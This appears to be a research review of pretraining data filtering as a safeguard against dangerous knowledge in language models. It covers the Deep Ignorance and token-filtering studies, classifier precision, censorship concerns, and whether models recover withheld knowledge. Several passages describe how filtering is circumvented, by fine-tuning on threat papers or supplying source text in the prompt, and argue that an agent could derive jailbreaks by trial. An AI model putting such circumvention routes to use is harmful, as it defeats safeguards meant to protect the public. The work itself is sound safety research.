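O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter so that most documents never reach the slower second stage. The first stage uses a blocklist of 6,178 specialised terms, which the researchers selected from those a large language model had extracted from the WMDP threat papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a ModernBERT classifier selects which of the remaining documents to keep. The most compute-intensive version of the filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

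On a test set that included web documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. More than a third of that test set was threat-related. The proportion is far smaller in ordinary web text, so precision is presumably much worse there. A random sample of the blocked terms includes "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", and the blocklist, which is the first stage of the filter, would flag a newspaper article that mentions both.

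O'Brien and colleagues focused on two filtered models. The "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents (about 34 million) and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter handled pretraining documents the same way but used ModernBERT to review the flagged midtraining documents, so it removed only 4.96% of midtraining documents.

Many of WMDP's biology questions can be guessed from the answer options alone, which makes it harder to test what the models know. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when they saw only the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, leaving 868. They also ran a version in which the model sees the question without the list of options, and they checked which of the four answers it gave the highest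 probability as a continuation. This prevents the model from comparing the options and picking the odd one out.

**Scores of the *Deep Ignorance* models, in per cent**

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biological threats, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
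| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Guessing gives 25% on both threat tests, so the strongly filtered model did no better than chance with the options hidden. Applying Anthropic's formula to these scores gives a reduction of 42% to 50% with the options shown and 84% to 100% with them hidden. These figures look much better than Anthropic's 33%, but the models, filters and questions all differ. The gap between the two formats also suggests that test-taking skill accounts for some of the remaining multiple-choice score. If so, a model with no relevant knowledge might have scored above 25% on Anthropic's test too, and Anthropic's filter may have removed more knowledge than the 33% figure suggests.

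O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to multiple-choice exams. They trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both models gained about two points on the threat questions, and the gap between them remained.

Both studies share a weakness. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the collection that includes papers behind the test questions, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared their classifiers on answers to WMDP questions before testing the models on WMDP. A developer doesn't know in advance what a real attacker will ask, so filtering might well remove less of the knowledge that matters in practice than of the knowledge in the test.

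### Adding the knowledge back

An attacker who downloads a filtered open-weight model can train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning filtered models on the WMDP threat papers, which are about the best material such an attacker could hope for. After about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still did worse on the threat questions than the original unfiltered model.

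For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, used after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But a small amount of fine-tuning on the threat papers restored the model's scores, and so did fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same Wikipedia articles did not raise their scores at all. This is the strongest evidence that filtering had prevented the knowledge from forming rather than just hiding it.

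The attack also took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and its 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.1% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material, and point out that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That may deter an amateur, but it is unlikely to stop a state or an attacker content with published virology papers.

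A search tool is an easier way around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each about the abstract of a threat-related paper. The filtered models did little better than guessing when given only the question, but came close to the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. They had kept the general ability to find answers in a biology text, and an alignment research agent needs the same ability to read papers in its own field. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

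How bad this is depends on who controls the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for closed models, because a company could give a filtered model access to a library of dual-use documents only when it works for trusted users. They also remark that someone who can find the dangerous paper with a search tool doesn't need the model to find it, although the model may still help them understand it.

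O'Brien and colleagues also mixed deliberately wrong versions of the threat papers into midtraining, since false beliefs might protect a model better than ignorance does. This failed. The false documents slowed relearning slightly on one kind of test, but they often raised the model's score on others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text, even when false, made the models better at picking out likely answers.

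Their success also seems to conflict with the research on toxic language, in which some exposure to bad text made models easier to steer away from it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They did not test this hypothesis directly. If it is right, filtering could keep a research agent from knowing how to culture a pathogen but would do much less to make it honest.

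### Which abilities survived, and which nobody checked

Chen, Tucker and colleagues tested their filtered models on prose, code, mathematics, the whole of MMLU, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. For prose and code they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The chemistry and biology questions were the most likely to suffer because they are closest to the filtered material. They found no significant drop in any of the five abilities at their chosen threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy. More aggressive filtering did hurt chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues used the four general tests in the table above, none of which tests code or focuses on mathematics.

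Even these general results are less precise than they look. The weakly filtered model beat the unfiltered one by seven points on LAMBADA, though there is no obvious reason why removing virology should help a model guess the last word of a passage. The same paper also reports two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered baseline, 47.1% and 51.9%. If scores can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the filter, "no observed degradation" can't rule out a real loss of one or two points.

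Neither study tested alignment research. Models as small as those in *Deep Ignorance* would fail at it with or without the filter. Only a few companies could afford to train two versions of a model strong enough to run experiments on its own.

The general benchmarks are also a poor substitute. Filtering is attractive because a developer can remove a small specialist literature and destroy a model's knowledge of that subject while leaving its MMLU score almost unchanged. The alignment literature is also small and specialized, so if an imprecise filter removed half of the alignment papers in a corpus, a test of common sense or general knowledge would probably not show the loss.

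A filter aimed at weapons would probably leave most alignment papers in the training data. A paper on the inner workings of language models, for example, rarely mentions viral vectors. The papers at risk are those on testing models for biological misuse, because they share vocabulary with the documents the filter is meant to remove. A blocklist alone would delete many of them, and a good second-stage classifier might save some. This is a guess, but O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so anyone can check part of it by measuring how well the filtered and unfiltered versions predict the text of alignment papers on each topic. This would show whether the filter had removed some of what a researcher reads, though not whether a model can do research.

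It is also unclear how the results carry over to much larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering lowered performance on the withheld subject more for larger models. This trend is encouraging, but leading models are far bigger and may be better at working out missing facts from the remaining text.

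### What developers say they do

Data filtering is now a recognised safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, includes it among the measures that limit a model's capabilities. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, lists it as one of five current practices, alongside training after pretraining, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release.

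Developers' own documents are much vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, states that the company filtered more than 10 trillion tokens of text "for quality and safety". To keep out illegal content, OpenAI may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal ones. The summary does not mention weapons or give the amount of text removed. The template includes a specific question about content that is illegal in the EU, but virology papers that worry biosecurity experts are usually legal.

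Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 devotes one sentence to the cleaning of the training data and names "deduplication and classification" as methods. That sentence doesn't specify what the classifiers look for or whether the company now uses the CBRN filter from its 2025 experiment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developers removed sexually explicit content and sensitive personal data, and it describes filters tailored to individual harms as future work.

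Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to rely on a lack of dangerous knowledge to make Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra safe. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with a basic technical background. Its main protections against this are classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk, which would be pointless if the model had nothing useful to tell them. OpenAI also attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, but this use of data selection is meant to change how the model behaves rather than what it knows.

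O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who reported filtering did not describe their methods, how much data they removed or how it affected their models. They suggested that developers may have withheld these details because of competition and fear of copyright lawsuits. The OpenAI and Beam documents leave out the same details. As a result, the best public evidence on filtering still comes from models that nobody would use for alignment research.

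### The censorship objection

A filter that can remove virology from training data can also remove a massacre from the history a model learns. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue this in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper on alignment methods in general. They regard pretraining filtering as the deepest form of control, because a model cannot repeat what it never read unless somebody supplies it later. Users who get a refusal know that someone chose to withhold an answer, but they may not suspect that anything is missing when the model has never encountered an event.

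Chinese AI companies already filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values", according to a 2024 *Financial Times* report cited by Ball and Hackemann. Technically, this resembles the first stage of *Deep Ignorance*. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Although their makers had no wish to censor anything, Western models tend to give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because state control has shaped so much of the available text in that script.

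The best reply draws on Ball and Hackemann's own paper. They do not want alignment research to stop, and they judge pretraining filtering to be the hardest of the main methods to misuse. Filtering requires access to the whole training process, a lot of computing power and considerable expertise. A government or company with all of that has easier options, such as a hidden instruction to the model or a classifier that blocks its answers. Chinese companies were also filtering by keyword before either of the 2025 experiments appeared, so published research on weapons filters probably gives censors little new information.

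This reply addresses the worry that safety researchers are giving censors a tool, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what a particular company has removed. Ball and Hackemann call for better auditing and for competition between models. A developer could make auditing much easier by publishing the categories it filters, the share of documents it removes from each, and the change in test scores. It would not have to publish the documents themselves, which attackers could use. O'Brien and colleagues reported this information while keeping their removed documents private.

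## Why is ordinary text hard to sort into safe and harmful?

The filters in the 2025 experiments either kept or removed each document. Some of their mistakes come from misinterpreting the text, but even a careful human expert would find a lot of ordinary text hard to sort.

Some words change their meaning with the context. "Virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, and a filter that looks for words about poisons will also find papers on poisoned training data. Silva (2026) had the same problem when sorting conference papers by topic for *Whose Safety?*, because "alignment" can refer to lining up two images as well as to an AI system's values. Silva therefore used a language model instead of a keyword list. Ambiguous words are probably the easiest difficulty to overcome, since a classifier that reads the surrounding sentences can usually tell which meaning the writer intended.

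Harmful passages also turn up inside useful documents. A harmless parallel is the French in the training data of GPT-2, a language model that Alec Radford and others trained on English documents in 2019. A few of these documents contained a short stretch of French, and the model learned some basic French from them. Neil Rathi and Radford return to this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A filter that removes whole documents would have to discard a lot of good English to keep a model from learning French this way.

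Documents that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. A traveller might need a rail timetable, a map of the bus routes and a notice about weekend closures to work out how to reach the coast on a Sunday. Someone might likewise combine several innocuous papers to work out a harmful procedure that none of them describes. A filter that scores documents one at a time has no basis for removing any of them. Rathi and Radford add that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it. Arithmetic exercises, for instance, probably help a model calculate drug doses, even though they aren't medical texts.

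People also describe attacks in order to defend against them. A leaflet on recognising scam emails usually reprints one, and a paper on defending models against jailbreaks often includes prompts that worked. A model trained on such a paper learns from every sentence, whatever the writer's purpose. A filter that sorts by purpose will therefore keep the attack along with the defence, while one that sorts by content will remove both. Even a classifier that identified the paper's purpose and content perfectly would not remove this trade-off.

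### How a good classifier removes ten million harmless documents

Harmful documents are also rare, so even a filter with low error rates can flag many more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose a corpus contains one billion documents, of which 0.1% are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful documents (its recall) and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). These numbers are invented, but many developers would be glad to have a filter this accurate.

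**An invented corpus of one billion documents**

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |

The filter misses 50,000 harmful documents and removes about 10 million harmless ones. Only about 9% of what it removes is harmful:

precision = 950,000 ÷ (950,000 + 9,990,000) ≈ 0.087

Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents flags about ten of them for every harmful document in the data. To reach a precision of 50%, meaning that half of the flagged documents are harmful, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to just under 0.1%.

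A test set rich in harmful documents, like the one for *Deep Ignorance*, can make a classifier look much better than it is on the full corpus. If a third of the test documents are harmful, the same classifier has a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 0.96, compared with an F1 score of 0.16 on the full corpus.

A developer might reasonably accept losing 1% of the harmless text if the errors were spread evenly, but a classifier makes most of its mistakes on documents that resemble the harmful ones. Suppose 20,000 of the billion documents are alignment papers. At the average rate, the filter would remove 200 of them. If it removed a fifth instead, 4,000 papers would be missing from the training data, but the corpus would shrink by only a further 0.0004%. Even if the filter removed all 20,000, the overall false positive rate would still round to 1%, so the developer couldn't detect the loss from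 that rate.

Whether a fifth is realistic depends on what the filter targets. Silva classed 2,182 of 69,290 papers from ten large conferences as AI safety research. Judging by their abstracts, 21.4% of these safety papers involve designing attacks. A filter for knowledge about attacking models could flag all of those attack papers and be working as intended. A weapons filter should flag far fewer safety papers, because Silva found only 11 that were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities and one that was mainly about biological risk. Those counts exclude system cards and other company reports, where developers publish many of their capability tests.

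A developer can guard against such losses by measuring false positives separately for each field that matters. An expensive language model could check 20,000 papers, and people could read the 4,000 the filter flagged.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tried to solve the problem of mixed documents by filtering individual tokens. They wanted to keep a model from learning medicine while preserving what it learned about neighbouring subjects, especially biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with enough medicine for an ordinary small model to learn some.

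Even medicine has no obvious boundary. Rathi and Radford based their definition of it mostly on the topics in three medical tests. Their definition includes virology, neurology and the pharmaceutical industry but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. Another team could defend a different list, and its filter would remove different text.

They then needed examples of medical and non-medical tokens, which are much harder to find than medical and non-medical documents. To get them, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's activations into a large set of features. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as references to health information. Theirs had about 16,000 features, and other researchers had built it for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked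 out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical features left.

A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600 features. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, and the program repeated this step until it found no more. The second rule lets the program mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where a keyword search would mark only "catheter".

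Running Gemma over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled only a sample and used it to train a classifier that needs less compute. They built the classifier on a pair of small language models that read the text in opposite directions. Reading in both directions helps with words like "virus", whose meaning may depend on a phrase later in the sentence. On web pages, the final classifier had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for one built on ModernBERT, a larger general-purpose model.

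Ordinary documents often mix medical and non-medical text. The classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents, and more than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37% of all documents. A separate document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore have discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text.

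Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the training program ignores how well it predicts them. The sentence stays intact, though the model may learn something about the medical words from seeing them in context. In token removal, the training program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which hides the word but leaves gaps in the text.

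They varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Their "compute slowdown" compares the two amounts:

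slowdown = compute used for the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to match it on medical text

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned from its training data, not how hard it would be for an attacker to teach it medicine afterwards.

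The 7,000 figure is probably less exact than the 30. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute rose roughly with the square of model size. By this rough calculation, one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would train a model of about 22 million parameters. Their smallest model had 61 million, so the figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the models they compared. Still, both kinds of filtering clearly became more effective as the models grew, and token filtering beat document filtering at every size.

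In smaller models, filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training, so a developer can't expect much from filtering only the last part of the pretraining data.

Predicting text is only a proxy for answering medical questions, so Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their largest models to take tests. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' written answers to common health questions, for which the paper gives conflicting figures. According to the main text, token filtering made the answers ten times less correct and four times less relevant and coherent. The figure caption gives factors of up to twenty for correctness and three for relevance and coherence. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

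Many of the wrong answers were fluent. For example, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying and social media among the causes of botulism. An alignment research agent might produce similar confident nonsense when asked to assess an attack it had never read about.

### The cost next to the boundary

The paper also gives two accounts of how filtering affected biology scores. In the main text, Rathi and Radford report no noticeable loss in any subject they wanted to keep, but the caption to the figure with the test scores mentions a slight loss in biology from token filtering and none in other sciences or the humanities. A slight loss is believable, since biology shares many words and ideas with medicine.

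For a model that must study attacks, the neighbouring subject is defence. Attack and defence overlap far more than medicine and biology do, so the damage to the model's knowledge of defence would probably be greater than the damage Rathi and Radford observed.

Token filtering might still help with papers that contain both an attack and a defence. In the leaflet about scam emails, a filter could blank out the reprinted email and leave the advice. A model trained on the remaining text would know that scams exist and what people should do about them. In a jailbreak paper, the filter might remove the working prompts and keep the explanation of the defence. Rathi and Radford only separated one topic from another. Telling an attack from a defence within a topic requires a different kind of judgement, which they did not test. They suggest their results probably extend to filtering out text about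 how developers evaluate and monitor AI systems, but this is also a hypothesis.

### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. They were testing whether a model without medical knowledge would be bad at recognising medical questions, and so hard to train to refuse them, as the results on toxic language might suggest.

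The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

One explanation is that a filtered model can recognise withheld technical material just by noticing unfamiliar words. Insults are harder to recognise because they usually combine familiar words in a hostile way. If this is right, a developer could withhold the technical vocabulary of weapons production from a model and still train it to refuse questions about the subject. Many jailbreaks, like insults, are written in everyday language, so unfamiliar words would give a filtered model little help in recognising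 them.

The filtered models were also worse at distinguishing between areas of medicine. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, using the activations of their 61-million-parameter models. The probes worked much worse on models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model, even though both kinds of model could distinguish medicine from everything else about equally well. They conclude that filtering does not allow fine-grained control over several subjects within the domain being filtered out.

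This hardly matters if the developer wants the model to refuse the whole subject. But an alignment research agent may need to discuss one kind of attack and refuse to help with another, or recognise which of several attacks a monitor has missed. If attacks on AI models were its forget domain, it might be unable to tell most of them apart. Rathi and Radford ran this test only on very small models, so larger ones may do better. In their broader test, which asked models to tell medicine from non-medicine, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models shrank as model size increased.

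### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels in about 11% of its decisions, and those labels also contained mistakes. To measure the effect of such errors, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained new models on the resulting data. The first few extra errors made the filter much less effective, but adding more made less difference once there were many.

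Real classifier errors also do more damage than random ones because they tend to affect similar documents. A classifier that mistakes one jailbreak defence paper for an attack manual will probably make the same mistake with hundreds of similar papers, which removes a whole line of research from the model's training data.

Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of everything else, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. More aggressive filtering still lowered their models' performance in every area. The approach suits a subject like general biology, which is covered on many web pages, but not a literature of 20,000 papers, where a result that appears in only two or three papers can easily be lost.

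Medical text is also common enough to make filtering look easier than it would be for text about weapons. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in their corpus as medical. If 18% of the documents in the invented corpus were harmful, the invented filter would have a precision of about 95% instead of 9%. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a filter works when its target text is extremely rare.

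Their results on rough labels are more encouraging. When they gave every token the label of its whole document, the token classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on precise labels. Token classifiers trained on the output of a much weaker classifier also outperformed it, while document classifiers trained the same way did worse than the weaker one. A developer who wanted to filter out attacks could therefore start from a list of attack papers instead of marking every dangerous sentence.

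Glarou and Jaggi give a reason for caution about token labels. They trained models to become worse at predicting medical text, and medicine was harder to relearn when this training covered whole documents than when it covered only the tokens labeled medical. They suspect that errors in the token labels explain part of the difference. Some training methods tolerate missing labels, but experiments on them don't always involve sorting mixed text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), for example, gave each dataset a single label.

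### Can a classifier find alignment papers?

A developer who wants to keep a filter from removing alignment research has to be able to identify it. In an early attempt, Kirchner and colleagues' *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected alignment writing and trained a classifier to recognise it. The classifier easily rejected papers on quantum physics, but it was much worse at rejecting the other AI papers that alignment researchers cite, where its AUC was 0.75. This means that it would score a random alignment paper above a random cited AI paper three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing.

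That result is four years old, and later classifiers use better language models, but the field is still hard to define. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, built a classifier for AI safety articles. It started with rough rules based on keywords and other clues, each with a precision of at least 74% on a set of test articles. ETO used the rules to label a larger set automatically, trained the classifier on those labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO acknowledges in *Still a drop in the bucket* that AI safety has no single authoritative definition, so it chose a very broad one. Any scientific field is hard to sort because of the blurred boundaries and changing terms that CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes, and alignment is a young field whose terms are still changing.

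Keywords are an unreliable guide to what a paper is about. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of alignment in research on language processing, began with abstracts that contained at least two terms from a list. Annotators then read 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 of the papers (63%) focused on alignment.

Silva built a more elaborate classifier to find out how often AI safety research addresses racial harm. In the first pass, a cheap language model processed the title and abstract of every paper and kept any that might be about safety or ethics. A second pass confirmed 2,182 of the 3,172 papers that the first had marked as safety. When Silva repeated both passes with a model from a different developer, the two models' decisions matched 98% of the time in the first pass and 85% in the second.

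The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because most papers passed, and two people who approved most papers without reading them would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for the first pass and 0.46 for the second. One of the researchers also read the papers on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original labels for 73% of them.

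Even high agreement would only show that the two models applied Silva's definition in the same way. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted papers from some of the same conferences, using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model. Silva's classifier labelled only 27.3% of their safety papers as safety. Silva attributes this largely to different definitions, since Roytburg and Miller counted work on robustness and on explaining model decisions as safety, while Silva put it in a separate category. If a developer used Silva's narrower definition to choose which alignment papers to protect, the filter could still remove much of that work.

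Such a classifier could still be useful as a second check. Suppose it had 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the developer ran it on the 10.9 million documents that the filter removed from the invented corpus. It would restore 3,800 of the 4,000 lost alignment papers, along with about 109,000 other documents, roughly 9,500 of them harmful. Many developers would accept this, since the filter had already missed 50,000 harmful documents. But the calculation assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often on every kind of document. Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that it would make far more mistakes on papers close to alignment, including research on attacking AI models.

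A developer could avoid some of these errors by keeping everything published by a list of known conferences, forums and research groups. This would miss work by newcomers, and it would keep papers with dozens of working jailbreaks in an appendix. A classifier would correctly label such a paper as alignment research. Token filtering might keep the paper and blank out the appendix, but the developer would first have to decide whether the research agent needs to read the appendix.

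## Can a model recover what was withheld?

Suppose the developer blanks out the appendix of jailbreaks before training a research agent. The agent could still acquire that knowledge in three ways, and blocking one would not block the others. It could work out the attacks from the papers it did read, someone could train it further on the missing pages, or it could find the original paper with a search tool and read the appendix in its context.

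### Inference from the remaining text

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but they can also reach conclusions without doing so. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the text the model is processing. This can happen during training or when the model answers. For example, if a model immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born, it has combined two facts without writing down the year.

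A developer who removes a dangerous fact from training data may leave hints about it in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) therefore tested whether models can infer a fact from scattered hints. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337", such as 16,900 km to Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away from it, and no example gave its real name or country. They then asked the model which city it was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model consistently did better than a baseline, so it had at least partly inferred that City 50337 was Paris. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, but results were inconsistent across tasks, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs.

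Inference was fairly easy in the Paris experiment. The model was trained on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city and had already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar place. After a developer filters out weapons text, the remaining hints are likely to be fewer and vaguer, and the model has no stored answer to connect them to.

Newer models are better at this kind of reasoning. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and later inferred which of them had produced a piece of text, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that recent models can combine two or three stored facts without written reasoning, which Evans calls a notable update on earlier work. This ability matters when individually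 harmless documents become harmful in combination. But a question like the one about Taylor Swift specifies which facts to combine, and someone who lacks the dangerous knowledge may not know what to ask.

A model may fill in withheld information incorrectly. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences in the five language models they tested. The models learned to associate concepts whether or not the concepts were related. A novice who asked a filtered model for a dangerous procedure would have trouble telling a correct inference from a false one.

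### How much the rest of the data can replace

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a missing skill a model picks up from everything else it learns. In one experiment, they trained models to predict chess moves but used loss masking to withhold the training signal whenever a player was in check.

The largest model examined this way, with 64 million parameters, put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Yet when there were several legal replies, its highest-rated legal reply was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. Models trained only on games without any checks did about as well. They had learned from ordinary play which replies were good, and mainly lacked the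 rule that they had to respond to check. Other skills depended more on examples of the skill itself. A model trained on molecules written as text, but never trained to close a ring of atoms, gave the correct closing symbol a probability of only 0.0004.

For chess, Marosi and Antal derived a formula for what happens when a share *f* of the examples remains, as it would after an imperfect filter:

odds of a legal reply = odds in a fully trained model × (*f* + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)

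Here τ measures how much the model learns about the skill from the rest of its data, relative to what it learns from the skill's own examples. It was about 0.15 early in training and about 0.015 in the best models. If the filter removes every example, the formula puts the model's odds at 13% of those of a model trained on all the examples when τ is 0.15, and at 1.5% when τ is 0.015. If a tenth of the examples remain, the figures are about 22% and 11%. So in the better models, the examples that the filter missed would contribute far more than inference from the rest of the data. The formula also worked for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model but was less accurate for several other skills, so it may not hold for virology or jailbreaks.

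*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), provides evidence from biology. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, written as letters, much as ordinary language models learn from words. The researchers trained versions of a model called ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left all viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. They then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using rank correlation with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest with the full data, and by 0.071 with the filtered data.

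The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the improvement without training on any viral proteins, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. When the researchers removed only some virus families, the models lost ability mostly on those families. Data on the remaining viruses did little to make up for the missing data.

### Could an alignment researcher derive the attacks?

None of these experiments tests whether a model can invent a technique. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They took three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and used unlearning to suppress the models' knowledge of one classic algorithm at a time, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then gave each model a programming problem that required a solution as fast as the suppressed algorithm.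 Each model could reason in writing, run code and revise its answer after a failure, and it had 128 attempts at each algorithm.

Between them, the models rediscovered 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints. Dijkstra's method was among the easier ones, with success rates of 56% and 88% for the two models that reason at length. No model ever found the other nine. The 11 rediscovered algorithms were all among the 12 with the lowest difficulty ratings, and the models failed on all six with higher ratings.

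Some of the successes may have been recall, because unlearning often leaves knowledge in place. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes how a questioner can reconstruct an unlearned fact through indirect questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their results as a rough upper limit on what these models could invent. The limit applies only to small models, though, and a company would use a much more capable model for alignment research.

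An alignment researcher trying to derive jailbreaks would have the advantages that Zhao and colleagues gave their models. The goal is clear, and the researcher can try a prompt on a test model and see within seconds whether it worked. Many jailbreaks need no specialised facts, and the first person to find each kind did so without having read about it. So a capable research agent could probably derive many common attacks on AI models from general AI research knowledge, even if its developer had removed every paper on the subject. This is a judgement, since nobody seems to have run the experiment.

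Knowledge of how to cause biological harm is probably much harder to derive, because reasoning alone can't reveal how a particular organism behaves and a wrong guess doesn't produce an error message. Computer intrusion is closer to jailbreaks in this respect, because an agent can test ideas about software on its own machine, although it may get few chances against a well-defended system.

### Further training

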